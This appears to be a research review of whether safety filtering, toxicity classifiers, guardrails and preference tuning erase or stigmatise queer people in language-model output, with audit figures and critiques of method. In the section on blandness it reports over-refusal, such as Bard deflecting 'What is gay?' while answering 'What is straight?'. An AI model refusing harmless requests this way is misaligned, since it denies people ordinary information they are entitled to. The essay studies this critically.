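# Safety tuning, erasure and heteronormative defaults in language models

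## How language models are made safer and what can be lost

A large language model learns to produce text by predicting the next word across a vast collection of human writing. Some of that writing is abusive, and a model with no further treatment will produce abuse too. Developers therefore filter the training text, train the model towards better behaviour, and screen its inputs and outputs. Critics mostly accept that these measures reduce insults and threats, but they object that minority groups may still be missing from the model's text, or appear only in a few stock roles, while straight and cisgender people (those whose gender matches the sex on their birth record) remain the norm. Before ChatGPT was released, Tomasev, McKee and colleagues (2021) warned in *Fairness for Unobserved Characteristics* that automated moderation could censor queer expression even when its purpose was to protect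 people from abuse. "Queer" in this research covers lesbian, gay, bisexual, transgender and other people outside the straight and cisgender norm.

Suppose someone asks a model for a short story about a couple's wedding without indicating the couple's gender or sexuality. The model could insult gay people in the story. It could refuse, mistaking a request about marriage for a request to take sides in a political argument. Or it could write a pleasant story about a bride and a groom, and do the same every time even if asked for a thousand stories.

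A toxicity classifier, a program that scores text for insults, threats and similar open abuse, would flag only the insult. A refusal contains no abuse, and neither does any one of the thousand wedding stories. The problem is visible only across the whole batch, which has no same-sex couples, although a thousand real weddings in a country with same-sex marriage would very likely include some.

Something close to this has happened. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, collected 201 very short love stories about a nurse from Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, and had three other models judge each one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the stories averaged 0.990 for featuring a different-sex couple and 0.000 for featuring a same-sex couple. The fact that most couples are straight does not account for a zero. If the model gave even three love stories in a hundred to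 same-sex couples, a run of about 200 with none would come up roughly once in 450 tries. (The prompt did ask for realism, which may have nudged the model towards typical couples, and this is one prompt to one fairly old model.)

### Where the safety measures act

Developers filter data before any training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* describes the training text of a model from September 2026 as "curated and filtered for quality and safety". Some filters are blocklists, which drop any passage containing a listed word, and others are classifiers, which score the whole passage. In *Second Key Update*, a review of safeguards for an international panel, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) note that filtering may work better against complex behaviour, such as help with weapons, than against offensive text. Filtering can also remove text that isn't abusive.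 *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) surveyed filters intended to reduce harm and found that they consistently removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men.

Training on the remaining text produces a base model, which can continue a passage but has not been tuned for helpfulness or safety. The next step is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect example answers written by people or other models and train the base model to imitate them. The model learns content from these examples as well as a polite manner, so if every sample wedding story had a bride and a groom, it would learn that pattern too.

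In preference training, people compare or rate several answers to the same request, and the developer trains the model to make the preferred kind more likely, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the original model. Often a reward model, a second program trained to predict people's ratings, does most of the scoring. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Bengio and colleagues caution that the feedback can be inconsistent, incomplete or systematically flawed. In principle, a heteronormative default could arise even if no rater disliked gay couples, because a slight preference for the familiar version of a story would be enough to produce it.

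"Safety tuning" means supervised fine-tuning or preference training that aims to reduce harmful outputs. Developers seldom do it separately, because they use the same methods, often in the same training run, to make a model helpful, tidy and pleasant to talk to. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that both improves the model's reasoning and helps it follow the company's safety policies. This overlap makes it hard to attribute any side effect to safety tuning specifically.

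System instructions are text that a company places ahead of the user's message to tell the model how to behave in a given product. They don't change the model itself, but they can alter its output a good deal. In *Harm Laundering in GPT Models*, Wyer, Black and Al Moubayed (2026) ran GPT-5 with and without such text and got distinct sets of topics. Researchers who test a model through a developer's interface may therefore see rather different behaviour from what people see in the app.

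The last method is guardrails, which are separate filters that screen the user's request, the model's answer, or both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates this kind of filtering as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, though vulnerable to some attacks. Journalists often use "guardrails" for any safety measure, but the narrower sense matters because a guardrail can block a story that the model itself would write.

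In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) audited both ends of this sequence by running four data filters and three guardrails on sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Among sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, Meta's Llama-Guard flagged 38.1% of those mentioning transgender people and 21.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. The other two guardrails also flagged sentences mentioning transgender people more often. One of the data filters, a list of slurs, flagged sentences mentioning cisgender people slightly more often, because it contains no vocabulary about trans people.

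Two human annotators would have kept about nine in ten of the flagged sentences they read. The annotators were linguistics students, and the researchers chose the 500 sentences to over-represent disagreements between the systems, so this figure does not estimate the error rate on ordinary web text. The audit is good evidence of what these screens would remove, but it did not test what a model would write after training on the remaining text.

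### Erasure, stereotypes and defaults

Researchers call the possible loss a representational harm, meaning harm done by how a group is portrayed or left out, rather than by denying people jobs, loans or services. Engelmann and Susser (2026) observe in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* that work on fairness long focused on jobs and loans, because the systems of the time mostly made predictions for employers, lenders and courts. Chatbots mainly produce descriptions, so portrayal has become a more central concern.

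Stereotyping, the more familiar problem, occurs when a model ties a group to a narrow set of traits or roles. Erasure occurs when a model omits or plays down a group or its experiences. Engelmann and Susser use "erasure" only when a system gives one group the features of a more dominant one, and treat plain absence as a separate kind of omission. The broader sense, common elsewhere in the field, includes both.

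On either usage, someone who alleges erasure has to say what should have been there. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) includes this in its definition by requiring a stated alternative. For the wedding stories, the alternative might be the actual share of same-sex weddings, a more even mix, or stories that leave the couple's gender open. The verdict on the same thousand stories would depend on which alternative was chosen. Engelmann and Susser argue that accuracy cannot settle the matter, even though matching the real share may seem neutral, because an accurate picture can still help to keep a group in a lower position. Their argument has some force, and it means that part of the dispute over defaults is about values and cannot be resolved by counting.

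The wording of a prompt determines which of these harms a test can detect. Unmarked prompts, such as one about "a neighbour", name no identity. They show who appears by default, so they are the natural place to look for erasure. Marked prompts, such as one about "a lesbian neighbour", show how a model portrays a group once the user has mentioned it, and stereotypes tend to appear there. *Unequal Voices* (2025), for instance, reports that models write identifiably different text for queer and non-queer contexts. A model might write a good story about two brides when asked but never write one otherwise, so marked prompts alone can miss erasure.

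Rios-Sialer's nurse stories show both effects. When the experiment supplied the opening "At the altar, the nurse and his partner", the average same-sex score rose from zero to 0.199. With "her partner", it was 0.007. So the model could write same-sex couples, but it did so mainly when the nurse was male, which looks a lot like a stereotype.

A heteronormative default is the assumption that a person is straight, and usually cisgender, unless the text says otherwise. A model can make this assumption despite fairly strong hints to the contrary. *ProText* (2026), a benchmark for misgendering, includes a passage in which Eli Thompson cooks dinner for "the husband". The quoted lines don't state Eli's gender, though Eli is usually a man's name. A GPT model asked to rework the passage wrote "her husband". A Gemini model reworked a message from someone whose girlfriend or partner, Emma, had just left,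 and called Emma "his partner" although the quoted message did not give the writer's gender. Such errors and other mishandling of gender-neutral text outside the benchmark's main test made up 2.2% of the data. That rate is low, but the assumption would have few chances to appear in a benchmark that rarely mentions spouses.

### Two meanings of "bland"

People who call safe models bland may mean that the answers are all alike. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four current models for a story, with no further instructions, and collected 20,000 stories. At least one of the same 11 words appeared in 88.3% of them. About half had a lighthouse, and a quarter had a character called Elias.

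These words appear far less often in published fiction and in the training data. Only 3.8% of the stories in the data used to tune OLMo 3, an open model whose training text is public, included any of the 11 words. The share was 8.0% in the preference data and 3.0% in the supervised examples. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that tuning steers models towards the most innocuous stories available, but they leave that for others to test.

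The other meaning of "bland" is evasive neutrality, where a model avoids a subject or adds excessive caveats. *Can We Build AI That Does Not Harm Queer People?*, an opinion column in Communications of the ACM, reports that for some time Google's chatbot Bard answered "What is gay?" with a canned reply that gave no information, while it treated "What is straight?" as inoffensive. This is an example of over-refusal, which means declining or deflecting a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Developers now measure over-refusal and try to reduce it. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests or add judgmental caveats, so an old example of evasion is weak evidence about current systems.

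Both sorts of blandness are distinct from erasure. A model could write a thousand wedding stories that differ in setting, plot and tone but are all about straight couples. It could also tell every user the same story about two grooms, which would be extremely repetitive but would not leave out gay men.

### Three claims and the evidence for them

The charge against safety tuning combines three claims:

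1. Open abuse falls as developers add safety measures.
2. Erasure or stereotyping persists in the resulting models, or grows.
3. Safety tuning causes that erasure or stereotyping.

A reader can accept the claims about abuse and erasure but reject the claim about cause. The column in Communications of the ACM explains why a model might have a straight default before anyone tunes it. Machine learning reproduces the patterns in its data, which contain fewer examples of a minority than of the majority, and many of the examples of queer people are hostile. Alignment, which means training a model towards intended behaviour, adds a signal against the bad patterns but doesn't change the data. On this account, the thousand brides and grooms could reflect a default in the base model that tuning failed to correct.

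There is still reason to suspect that safety tuning makes heteronormative defaults worse. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, points out that safety work rewards consistency, since a model should refuse a dangerous request however the user phrases it, whereas fair representation needs variety. Training for consistency could reduce variety. But a model can consistently refuse to help make explosives and still vary the couples in its wedding stories, so researchers need to measure whether tuning has this effect and how large it is. Tuning might create a heteronormative default, strengthen it, leave it unchanged or weaken it, and the finished model looks much the same in the first three cases.

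Most of the available evidence comes from audits that test finished models at one date. For example, Rios-Sialer's 201 love stories show a very strong default in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but not whether the base model had it too. Anthropic does not publish its base models, so outsiders have no easy way to check.

Wyer and colleagues compared successive OpenAI models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5, by giving them the same sentence openings. Clusters of text about sexual violence had disappeared by GPT-4, but the gap between women and men in regard, a score for how favourably a text presents a group, tended to widen with release date. The comparison shows how outputs changed across releases, but the models also differ in size, training data and much else, so safety tuning is one of several possible causes.

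The strongest design is a staged comparison, which tests the same model before and after a tuning step. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) compared the base and tuned versions of Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, by drawing ten answers to each of 200 questions and grouping those with similar wording. The base model averaged 9.26 distinct answers out of ten, and the tuned model averaged 3.58. Tuning reduced variety here, but the questions came from a test of truthfulness, where agreement can be desirable, and the experiment did not examine identity. It also did not separate the effect of safety tuning from that of the rest of the tuning, which also taught the model to follow instructions. To isolate the effect of safety tuning, researchers would need two versions of a model whose training differed only in the safety examples.

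## Word filters, toxicity classifiers and detoxified models

The simplest safety filter is a list of banned words, and the best-documented example is the one used for C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus. Google researchers built this collection of web text to train a language model called T5. They started with the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl and removed fragments, placeholder text and anything that did not look like English. They also removed every page containing a word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", which was originally made to keep those words out of a search engine's automatic suggestions. The list includes slurs and "porn", but also the word "sex".

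Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist. The blocklist had removed about 30 million of 395 million pages, or one in thirteen, but more than a fifth of the text, because the removed pages were about three times as long as the remaining ones. A single listed word is enough to remove a page of any length, and a long medical article has more chances to contain one than a short recipe does.

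When the researchers sorted 100,000 of the removed pages by vocabulary, only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups dealt with medicine, religion, law, politics and infant care. Of the 22 kinds of identity term they checked, those for sexual orientation had the strongest association with removal. "Heterosexual" was one of them, so the list caught talk of sexuality in general. The burden is still uneven, since a page about a bride and groom has little reason to use the word "heterosexual", while a page about two brides may well say "lesbian" or "same-sex marriage". (The second phrase contains a listed word, which may be how the list caught some of these pages.)

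The researchers also read a random sample of removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", apparently 50 for each word. They judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be inoffensive or non-sexual, and several were about same-sex marriage or dating. With samples this small, the true shares could easily be anywhere from 13% to 35% for "lesbian" and from 24% to 50% for "gay". Even so, most of the removed pages with these words were probably the kind the list was meant to catch.

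Removal rates differed more by dialect. The blocklist removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of pages in Hispanic-aligned English, against 6.2% in White-aligned English, the variety associated with white Americans. The researchers assigned dialects with a model trained on tweets, which may not work as well on web pages. If that model treats swear words as a sign of dialect, part of the gap results from the method, because the blocklist also removes pages for containing swear words.

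Google built T5's vocabulary from the filtered text, so it has no entry for "sex", and the model splits the word into "s" and "ex". Dodge and colleagues predicted that models trained on C4 would handle text about minorities poorly, but they did not test whether T5 did.

*What Are They Filtering Out?* applied the same list to unselected Common Crawl text, one sentence at a time, and counted mentions of people with entries in Wikidata, a public database. The list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. At those rates, women's share of mentions of Western people would fall from 20.6% to 20.3%, a small change compared with the existing imbalance. A list of slurs and three toxicity classifiers each removed less than 1% of mentions of any group. Among the Western women in sentences that any of these five filters flagged, the most common occupation was "pornographic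 actor".

Developers also filter for quality by keeping pages that resemble a trusted source. This step removed far more text, with the opposite skew. A filter modelled on Wikipedia removed 15.1% of mentions of Western men and 12.7% of mentions of Western women. Who appears in the filtered data therefore depends on the whole sequence of filters. None of these counts covers sexual orientation, and the losses would be higher under C4's rule of removing whole pages.

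### The first before-and-after tests

In 2021 two groups ran experiments comparing models with and without safety measures, which the researchers called "detoxification". The models only continued text, and detoxification was much cruder than today's preference training, but the design of the experiments allows conclusions about cause.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tried four methods on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019:

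- Further training on comments that people had labelled as non-toxic.
- PPLM, which uses a toxicity classifier to nudge the model's internal state away from toxic text as it writes.
- GeDi, which combines the model's word probabilities with those of a smaller model trained on non-toxic text.
- Output filtering, which generates ten continuations and keeps the one that a classifier scores as least toxic.

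Their main measure was perplexity, which reflects how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 50 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if 50 next words were equally likely. Detoxification should raise perplexity on abusive text and leave it unchanged on other text. With PPLM, perplexity rose 2.1-fold on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and 4.3-fold on harmless tweets that mentioned a minority identity, such as "gay" or "Muslim".

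Tweets in African American English also suffered more than White-aligned tweets, and here the comparison is unusually clean, because the two sets were paired versions of the same messages. Untreated GPT-2 already had about three times the perplexity on the African American versions. As the researchers turned up the strength of GeDi, the ratio climbed to almost 400. Nobody would deploy a model in that condition, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size. (At GeDi's default strength perplexity was nearly infinite, and the main comparison used a hundredth of it.)

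Crowdworkers who compared continuations of 100 half-tweets also noticed the difference. They found the detoxified models less toxic than plain GPT-2 but worse at keeping to the topic, especially when the prompt was in African American English. Some of the general decline probably came from training the detoxification methods on website comments and testing them on tweets, but that mismatch doesn't obviously explain why the models did worse on minority text. The experiment pooled the identity words, so it gives no separate figure for gay or transgender people.

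In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind changed the training data itself. They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on C4, then trained others on versions of C4 with high-toxicity pages removed. The toxicity scores came from Perspective API, a Google classifier for online comments. They also tested PPLM and an output filter.

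The measures reduced toxicity, as intended. Given 25 tries at continuing a harmless prompt, the untreated model had a 44% chance of producing at least one continuation that Perspective scored as toxic. The strictest data filter cut that to 17%, the output filter alone to 5%, and the two together to 1%. Human raters agreed that toxicity had fallen.

Filtering raised the model's loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. Before filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering increased both losses, but the loss for women rose more. Of the four ethnic groups, text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase after it. Loss also rose more on tweets in African American English than on White-aligned tweets, as in the GPT-2 experiment.

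These filters were very strict. Only 0.6% of C4's pages had a toxicity score of 0.5 or more, but the strictest filter used a threshold of 0.05 and removed 78% of all pages. The researchers considered 0.7 to 0.9 a sensible threshold for moderating comments. The model trained on the remaining pages predicted text about as well as a model a third of its size trained on unfiltered data. Training another model on a random 22% of the pages would have shown how much of the damage came from having less training data.

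In this experiment, 4.1% of the outputs that Perspective scored as toxic contained the word "gay" before filtering, and 30.2% did after the strictest filter. The share rose because real abuse had become rarer, so false alarms made up more of what was left. It does not mean that the filtered model wrote about gay people more often or more abusively. As a rough check, one of the researchers read 50 continuations and judged 32% to be false alarms and another 34% unclear. The rise is good evidence that the classifier reacts to the word "gay". It also shows that a developer who kept pushing the toxicity score down would increasingly be removing that word from the model's output.

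Welbl and colleagues also proved that loss can barely rise even when a filter rejects nearly every text on some subject. If the filter lets through only a fraction ε of these texts, the filtered system still gives each one at least ε times its original probability. Loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, divided by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words), *n*, so it can rise by at most −ln(ε)/*n*.

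Suppose the filter accepts only one in a hundred million stories about weddings with two brides. For a story of 1,000 tokens, the loss per token rises by at most 18.4/1,000, or about 0.018. The strictest data filter added 0.17 even on C4's least toxic pages, so a rise of 0.018 would seem negligible, yet the system would practically never produce the story. A large gap in loss is therefore a sign of damage, but damage can also occur when the gap is small. Neither of these experiments gave models unmarked prompts and counted who appeared in the output.

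### Why classifiers react to identity words

Xu and colleagues trace the damage to the training data for toxicity classifiers. Many abusive comments target minorities, so words such as "gay" appear in abuse more often than "husband" does. Annotators also introduce errors, for instance by mistaking unfamiliar dialect for rudeness. A classifier trained on these comments will treat "gay" as evidence of toxicity because the word helps separate toxic comments from non-toxic ones.

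Suppose a classifier gives a page about a bride and groom a toxicity score of 0.02 and an equally cheerful page about two grooms 0.15, solely because the second contains the word "gay". A filter with a threshold of 0.05 keeps the first page and removes the second. Across millions of pages, this leaves fewer happy gay couples in the training data, and the model becomes worse at predicting text about them. The effect is more direct if the developer uses the classifier to steer the model as it generates text, because each step towards the word "gay" raises the score that the method is meant to lower.

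All four methods in the GPT-2 experiment relied on labelled toxicity data, and three of them made the model worse at predicting minority text in the same way. The fourth, output filtering, acts only after the model has written something, so perplexity could not measure its effect. These results fit well with the explanation that bias in the toxicity data caused the damage, but the researchers did not test this directly by repeating the experiment with an unbiased classifier.

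Reclaimed slurs are insults that members of the target group have taken up as ordinary or affectionate names for themselves, as many people have done with "queer". They are hard to classify because whether they are harmful can depend on who uses them. Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, made 109 templates from tweets by non-binary users and inserted different slurs into each. Six transgender and non-binary annotators judged 15.5% of the posts harmful if the writer belonged to the group the slur names, and 82.4% harmful if the writer did not.

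A classifier receives the same words whether or not their author belongs to the group they describe. The researchers tested the toxicity classifiers Perspective and Detoxify and the language models GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Mistral. The results were worst on 464 posts whose wording showed that the author was a group member ("some of us", for example). With a basic prompt, GPT-3.5 found 93% of the harmful posts, but only about 5% of the posts it flagged were harmful. No system scored above 0.24 with any prompt on F1, which combines those two percentages into a score from 0 to 1.

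The published figures imply that only about 15 of the 464 posts were harmful, and with so few, even a moderate rate of false alarms produces a very low F1. The templates were also hard cases by design, because they came from tweets that Detoxify had already scored as highly toxic. Still, GPT-3.5 must have flagged more than half of the harmless posts.

A further analysis suggests that the models were reacting to particular words. The particular slur in a post explained at most 5% of the variation in the annotators' judgements, but at least 19% of the variation in each language model's scores with only the basic prompt. When LLaMA 2 was told who had written the post and given worked examples, 40% of its flags on group members' posts were correct, up from 19%. Web page filters seldom have information about the author.

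### An audit of filters and guardrails

The systems in those studies are old by the standards of the field. The 2026 audit by Stranisci and colleagues included newer ones and the C4 blocklist. They picked out sentences that mentioned people's gender or region of origin from about 103,000 English Common Crawl pages, then ran seven systems on those sentences. The four filters were the C4 list, which they describe as a list of sexual vocabulary; Hatebase, a list of slurs; the toxicity classifier for Dolma, an open training corpus; and HateBERT, a classifier trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. The three guardrails were Meta's Llama-Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and an academic model called MD-Judge.

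The table gives the share of sentences that each system flagged, among those that at least one of the four filters had flagged.

| System | Cisgender mentions | Transgender mentions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 list (filter) | 48.5% | 76.8% | 1.58 |
| Hatebase (filter) | 5.7% | 3.5% | 0.61 |
| Dolma classifier (filter) | 23.0% | 20.5% | 0.89 |
| HateBERT (filter) | 0.1% | 0.1% | too rare to compare |
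| Llama-Guard (guardrail) | 21.5% | 38.1% | 1.77 |
| MD-Judge (guardrail) | 33.0% | 48.1% | 1.46 |
| Qwen3Guard (guardrail) | 43.6% | 68.3% | 1.57 |

Llama-Guard flagged transgender mentions 77% more often (38.1% against 21.5%, a ratio of 1.77). Qwen3Guard has a lower ratio but a wider gap, 24.7 percentage points against Llama-Guard's 16.6, because it flags more overall.

All three guardrails flagged transgender mentions more often, even though their developers define harm differently. The researchers treat this kind of agreement as evidence of systematic erasure. Among the filters, though, only the C4 list also flagged transgender mentions more often, so the pattern is less general than the paper's summary suggests. That list and all three guardrails also flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men. Results for non-binary people are mixed. The paper's table shows that Llama-Guard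 flagged 18.9% of non-binary mentions and 19.4% of men's, although the appendix describes a rise.

The sentence selection makes the ratios hard to interpret. In a separate set of 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, each guardrail flagged between 1.5% and 4.2%. In the set behind the table, the guardrails flagged even cisgender mentions at rates of 21.5% to 43.6%, so these sentences are very unusual. More than three quarters of the transgender mentions in the set contained a word from the sexual list, compared with under half of the cisgender ones. The guardrails may therefore be reacting to pornography, which often uses words for trans people, and not to trans people as such. Comparing the two groups only among sentences that the C4 list had flagged would help separate these explanations.

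The selection could also hide a larger disparity. Suppose the filters flag 1% of all cisgender mentions on the web and 4% of all transgender mentions. Then a filter and Llama-Guard would both flag about 0.2% of cisgender mentions and 1.5% of transgender mentions, a ratio of about seven. Without the overall rates, we can't tell whether 1.77 is too high or too low.

The C4 list flagged 99.3% of mentions of Central America, Qwen3Guard 98.7% and Llama-Guard 95.9%, whereas the list of slurs flagged 0.2%. Rates for the Caribbean and Northern America were much lower. A more likely explanation than the geographical bias the researchers discuss is that many of the sentences came from a few adult sites that repeat the same text with place names in it. The confidence intervals treat every sentence as independent, so they would not reveal such repetition. The same problem could affect the transgender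 figures, though those probably come from more varied pages.

The audit's most direct evidence that the systems make mistakes comes from the two linguistics students, who judged 500 sentences. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the filters flagged and 91.3% of those the guardrails flagged. One of these sentences, which reads like a review, uses a reclaimed slur to describe a lesbian character and also describes a drag queen who seems to stand for the activist Sylvia Rivera. Another, which the Dolma classifier flagged, explains how doctors examine warts.

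Other verdicts are more debatable. The students wanted to keep 22 sentences, including an advertisement for "call girls in Hyderabad", because removing them would make sex workers less visible. They marked 41 sentences for removal for treating sex workers as commodities. A reasonable person could put the Hyderabad advertisement in either group. The two students agreed on 85% of sentences, but because both kept most of the material, they would have agreed on about 72% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was therefore only 0.46.

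The question they answered also favoured keeping text, because it asked them to weigh the harm of removal against the harm of keeping. They saw each sentence without the page around it, so a tame sentence from a pornographic page would look harmless. The sample also leaned towards disputed sentences, which is another reason not to apply these percentages to the web at large.

The audit's main limitation is that it trained no model, so it can't show that flagging sentences changes one. It also fed the guardrails web sentences as if a user had typed them, which is not how they are normally used. Outsiders also can't tell which of these filters shaped the models people use now. *What Are They Filtering Out?* surveyed 55 technical reports and found that most developers do not release their filtering code, and that the more recent reports describe the filtering only in general terms. The audit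 makes erasure through filtering plausible, but the 2021 experiments remain the better evidence that filtering can change a model.

### What filtering achieves and how to limit the loss

Training on unfiltered web text can also harm minorities. In the small sample from C4, roughly two thirds of the removed pages that mentioned "gay" and over three quarters of those that mentioned "lesbian" were sexual or offensive. A model that learned these words mostly from pornography and insults would be unlikely to portray gay people well. After filtering, the DeepMind model became much less likely to produce abuse, and the people whom abuse targets have the most to gain from that. The main objection to the early filters is therefore that they also removed harmless text, and removed more of it for some groups than for others.

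More precise filters look possible. Welbl and colleagues thought that less biased classifiers might avoid the trade-off, though they did not build one. In the 2026 audit, the Dolma classifier flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones, so a toxicity classifier need not share the C4 list's bias. (The selection problem applies to this comparison too, and in the earlier test on unselected text the same classifier removed mentions of Western women three times as often as mentions of Western men.)

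Another approach is to correct the balance after filtering, as OpenAI did in 2022 for its image generator DALL·E 2. OpenAI found that filtering the training data could make existing biases worse. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* gives the example of the prompt "a ceo", for which the unfiltered model already drew more men than women, and filtering risked widening the gap.

To compensate, OpenAI gave more weight in training to the kinds of image that the filter had made scarcer. If a filter removes 14% of the images of women, for instance, counting each remaining one about 1.16 times restores the original total. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer but runs into unexpected side effects*, the filter had changed the frequency of the word "woman" by 14% and "man" by 6%, and reweighting reduced both changes to about 1%. OpenAI later loosened its filters too. Its *DALL·E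 3 System Card* reports that this enlarged the training set and reduced the model's bias against generating women.

A developer can filter out explicit material and undo much of the resulting imbalance by reweighting the remaining data, at least for women in images. It is less certain that this would work for queer people in text. Reweighting cannot restore a kind of story that the filter has removed entirely. It also aims only to restore the balance of the unfiltered data, which may already be skewed. In OpenAI's example, a model trained on the unfiltered data already produced mostly male chief executives. Similarly, if nearly every wedding in a corpus has a bride and a groom, that default would remain even after a perfect correction.

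## Preference training in open models: stigma and loss of variety

After a model has learned from filtered text, tuning determines much of how it writes. Researchers can compare the stages of tuning when a developer publishes a model's intermediate versions as well as the finished one. In *The Root Shapes the Fruit*, Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) used one such collection, from the company Contextual AI, to study how models write about people who disclose a gender identity.

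The collection has 16 models: four base models from 2023 and three tuned versions of each. The base models are two sizes of Pythia, a research model (2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters), and two of Meta's Llama (7 and 13 billion). One tuned version had only supervised fine-tuning, one had only direct preference optimization (DPO), and one had supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO.

DPO is a form of preference training that does not use a separate reward model. It takes two answers to the same request, one that people preferred and one they rejected, and adjusts the model to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. The usual penalty discourages the model from moving too far from a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model.

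### The gap in negative regard

The prompts came from TANGO, a test set about gender disclosure. Each one combines a name, a way of disclosing and an identity, as in "Alex is genderfluid" or "Alex came out as genderfluid". The 100 names, 18 ways of disclosing and 50 identities made 90,000 prompts. The researchers added the word "and", had each model continue the sentence five times, and used a classifier to label the regard in each continuation as positive, neutral or negative.

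The main measure is the share of continuations with negative regard for gender-diverse people (transgender, nonbinary and others) minus the share for people with a binary identity such as "woman" or "man". If the shares were 30% and 20%, the gap would be 10 percentage points.

| Model | Base | Supervised only | DPO only | Supervised, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.73 | 14.58 | 10.90 | 14.73 |
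| Pythia 6.9B | 11.34 | 12.53 | 7.98 | 15.51 |
| Llama 7B | 7.02 | 10.16 | 6.84 | 13.59 |
| Llama 13B | 3.86 | 12.28 | 9.48 | 13.06 |

All four base models already had a gap before tuning. Supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO widened it in three of them, more than tripling it in Llama 13B.

The paper reports that DPO applied directly to the base model significantly reduced the gap in three of the four models, but its 95% confidence intervals, which extend about one point either side of each figure, support a clear reduction only in the two Pythia models. The gap barely moved in Llama 7B and rose by 5.6 points in Llama 13B, far more than the margin of error. Perhaps the paper's count of three includes significant changes in either direction. The intervals also show that supervised fine-tuning alone clearly widened the gap only in the two Llama models. The rise of 1.2 points in Pythia 6.9B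 could be chance.

Averaged over the four models, supervised fine-tuning widened the gap by 3.2 points, while DPO alone narrowed it by 0.4. When DPO followed supervised fine-tuning, it widened the gap by another 1.8 points. The effect of DPO therefore depended on whether supervised fine-tuning came first. Because the supervised step accounted for more of the increase, these results weaken the case for blaming preference training in particular, but they support the broader complaint that tuning can make stigma worse.

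Ovalle and colleagues suggest a reason. DPO uses both answers in a pair, so even if the preferred answer is poor, the model learns mainly how that answer improves on the rejected one. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data uses only the preferred answers, and the model learns to imitate them. In one conversation in the data, a user asks for insults aimed at transgender people and the assistant eventually supplies a list of slurs. If people preferred that reply to something worse, supervised fine-tuning would train the model to imitate it. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by removing such examples and retraining.

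The experiment also can't isolate the effect of safety tuning. The preference data came from three sources: HH-RLHF, which Anthropic built to teach helpfulness and harmlessness; OASST, a set of assistant conversations; and SHP, which draws on Reddit. A search for a handful of terms such as "transgender" found 1,043 examples in SHP, 250 in HH-RLHF and 12 in OASST. About 80% of the matches therefore came from Reddit, including arguments over whether transgender athletes should compete in women's sport. A model that learned stigma from those threads would have learned it from data about which comments people liked, and few developers would call that safety training.

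The intervals reflect variation among generated texts, but each version was trained only once, so another run might have given a different gap. The only binary terms in the comparison are "girl", "woman", "boy" and "man". Many readers would take "Alex came out as a woman" to mean that Alex is transgender, which probably makes the measured gap smaller than it should be. The regard classifier may also react to identity words, as toxicity classifiers do. Such a bias, if constant, would inflate the figures but mostly cancel out in comparisons between training stages.

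### From neutral stories to hardship

The researchers also read some of the continuations that had changed most. One prompt introduces Gentle, an "out and proud bigender person". Base Llama 13B continued with a remark about transitioning slowly. After DPO, the model wrote that Gentle was "living a lie" and that she feared her bosses would fire her. The paper reports that the probability of negative regard rose from 5% to over 90%, but those figures look like the classifier's confidence about these two passages. They can't be the model's overall rates, because the gap for this version was under ten points.

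To see what these changes had in common, the researchers sampled 100 continuations that had been neutral in the base model and whose probability of negative regard rose by at least 75 percentage points after DPO, with or without the supervised step. The most common themes were social rejection, hardship and sex. Depending on the model, hardship accounted for 11% to 27% of the texts, while social rejection and sex each accounted for 4% to around 30%.

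The sample includes only texts that had become much worse, so it shows what deterioration looks like but not how often it happens. Some texts must have improved, at least in the Pythia models whose gap narrowed under DPO alone, but nobody sorted those into themes. It is also debatable whether every story of hardship is stigmatising. Transgender people do lose jobs because of prejudice, and a story about that can be sympathetic. The complaint is stronger if the model rarely writes anything else about them, but checking that would require a sample drawn from all its stories.

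### What the implicit reward reveals

DPO has no explicit reward model, but researchers can recover an implicit reward from the finished model. This reward depends on the logarithm of the ratio of the tuned model's probability for a sentence to the reference model's. It is positive if the sentence became more likely during DPO and negative if it became less likely.

Ovalle and colleagues applied this to WinoQueer, a collection of stigmatising statements that LGBTQ+ people helped to compile. They used 15,600 pairs of sentences that differ only in the group mentioned, such as "Transgender people are unfit for professional work" and the same claim about cisgender people, and counted how often the sentence about the gender-diverse group had the higher reward. An unbiased model would score about 50%.

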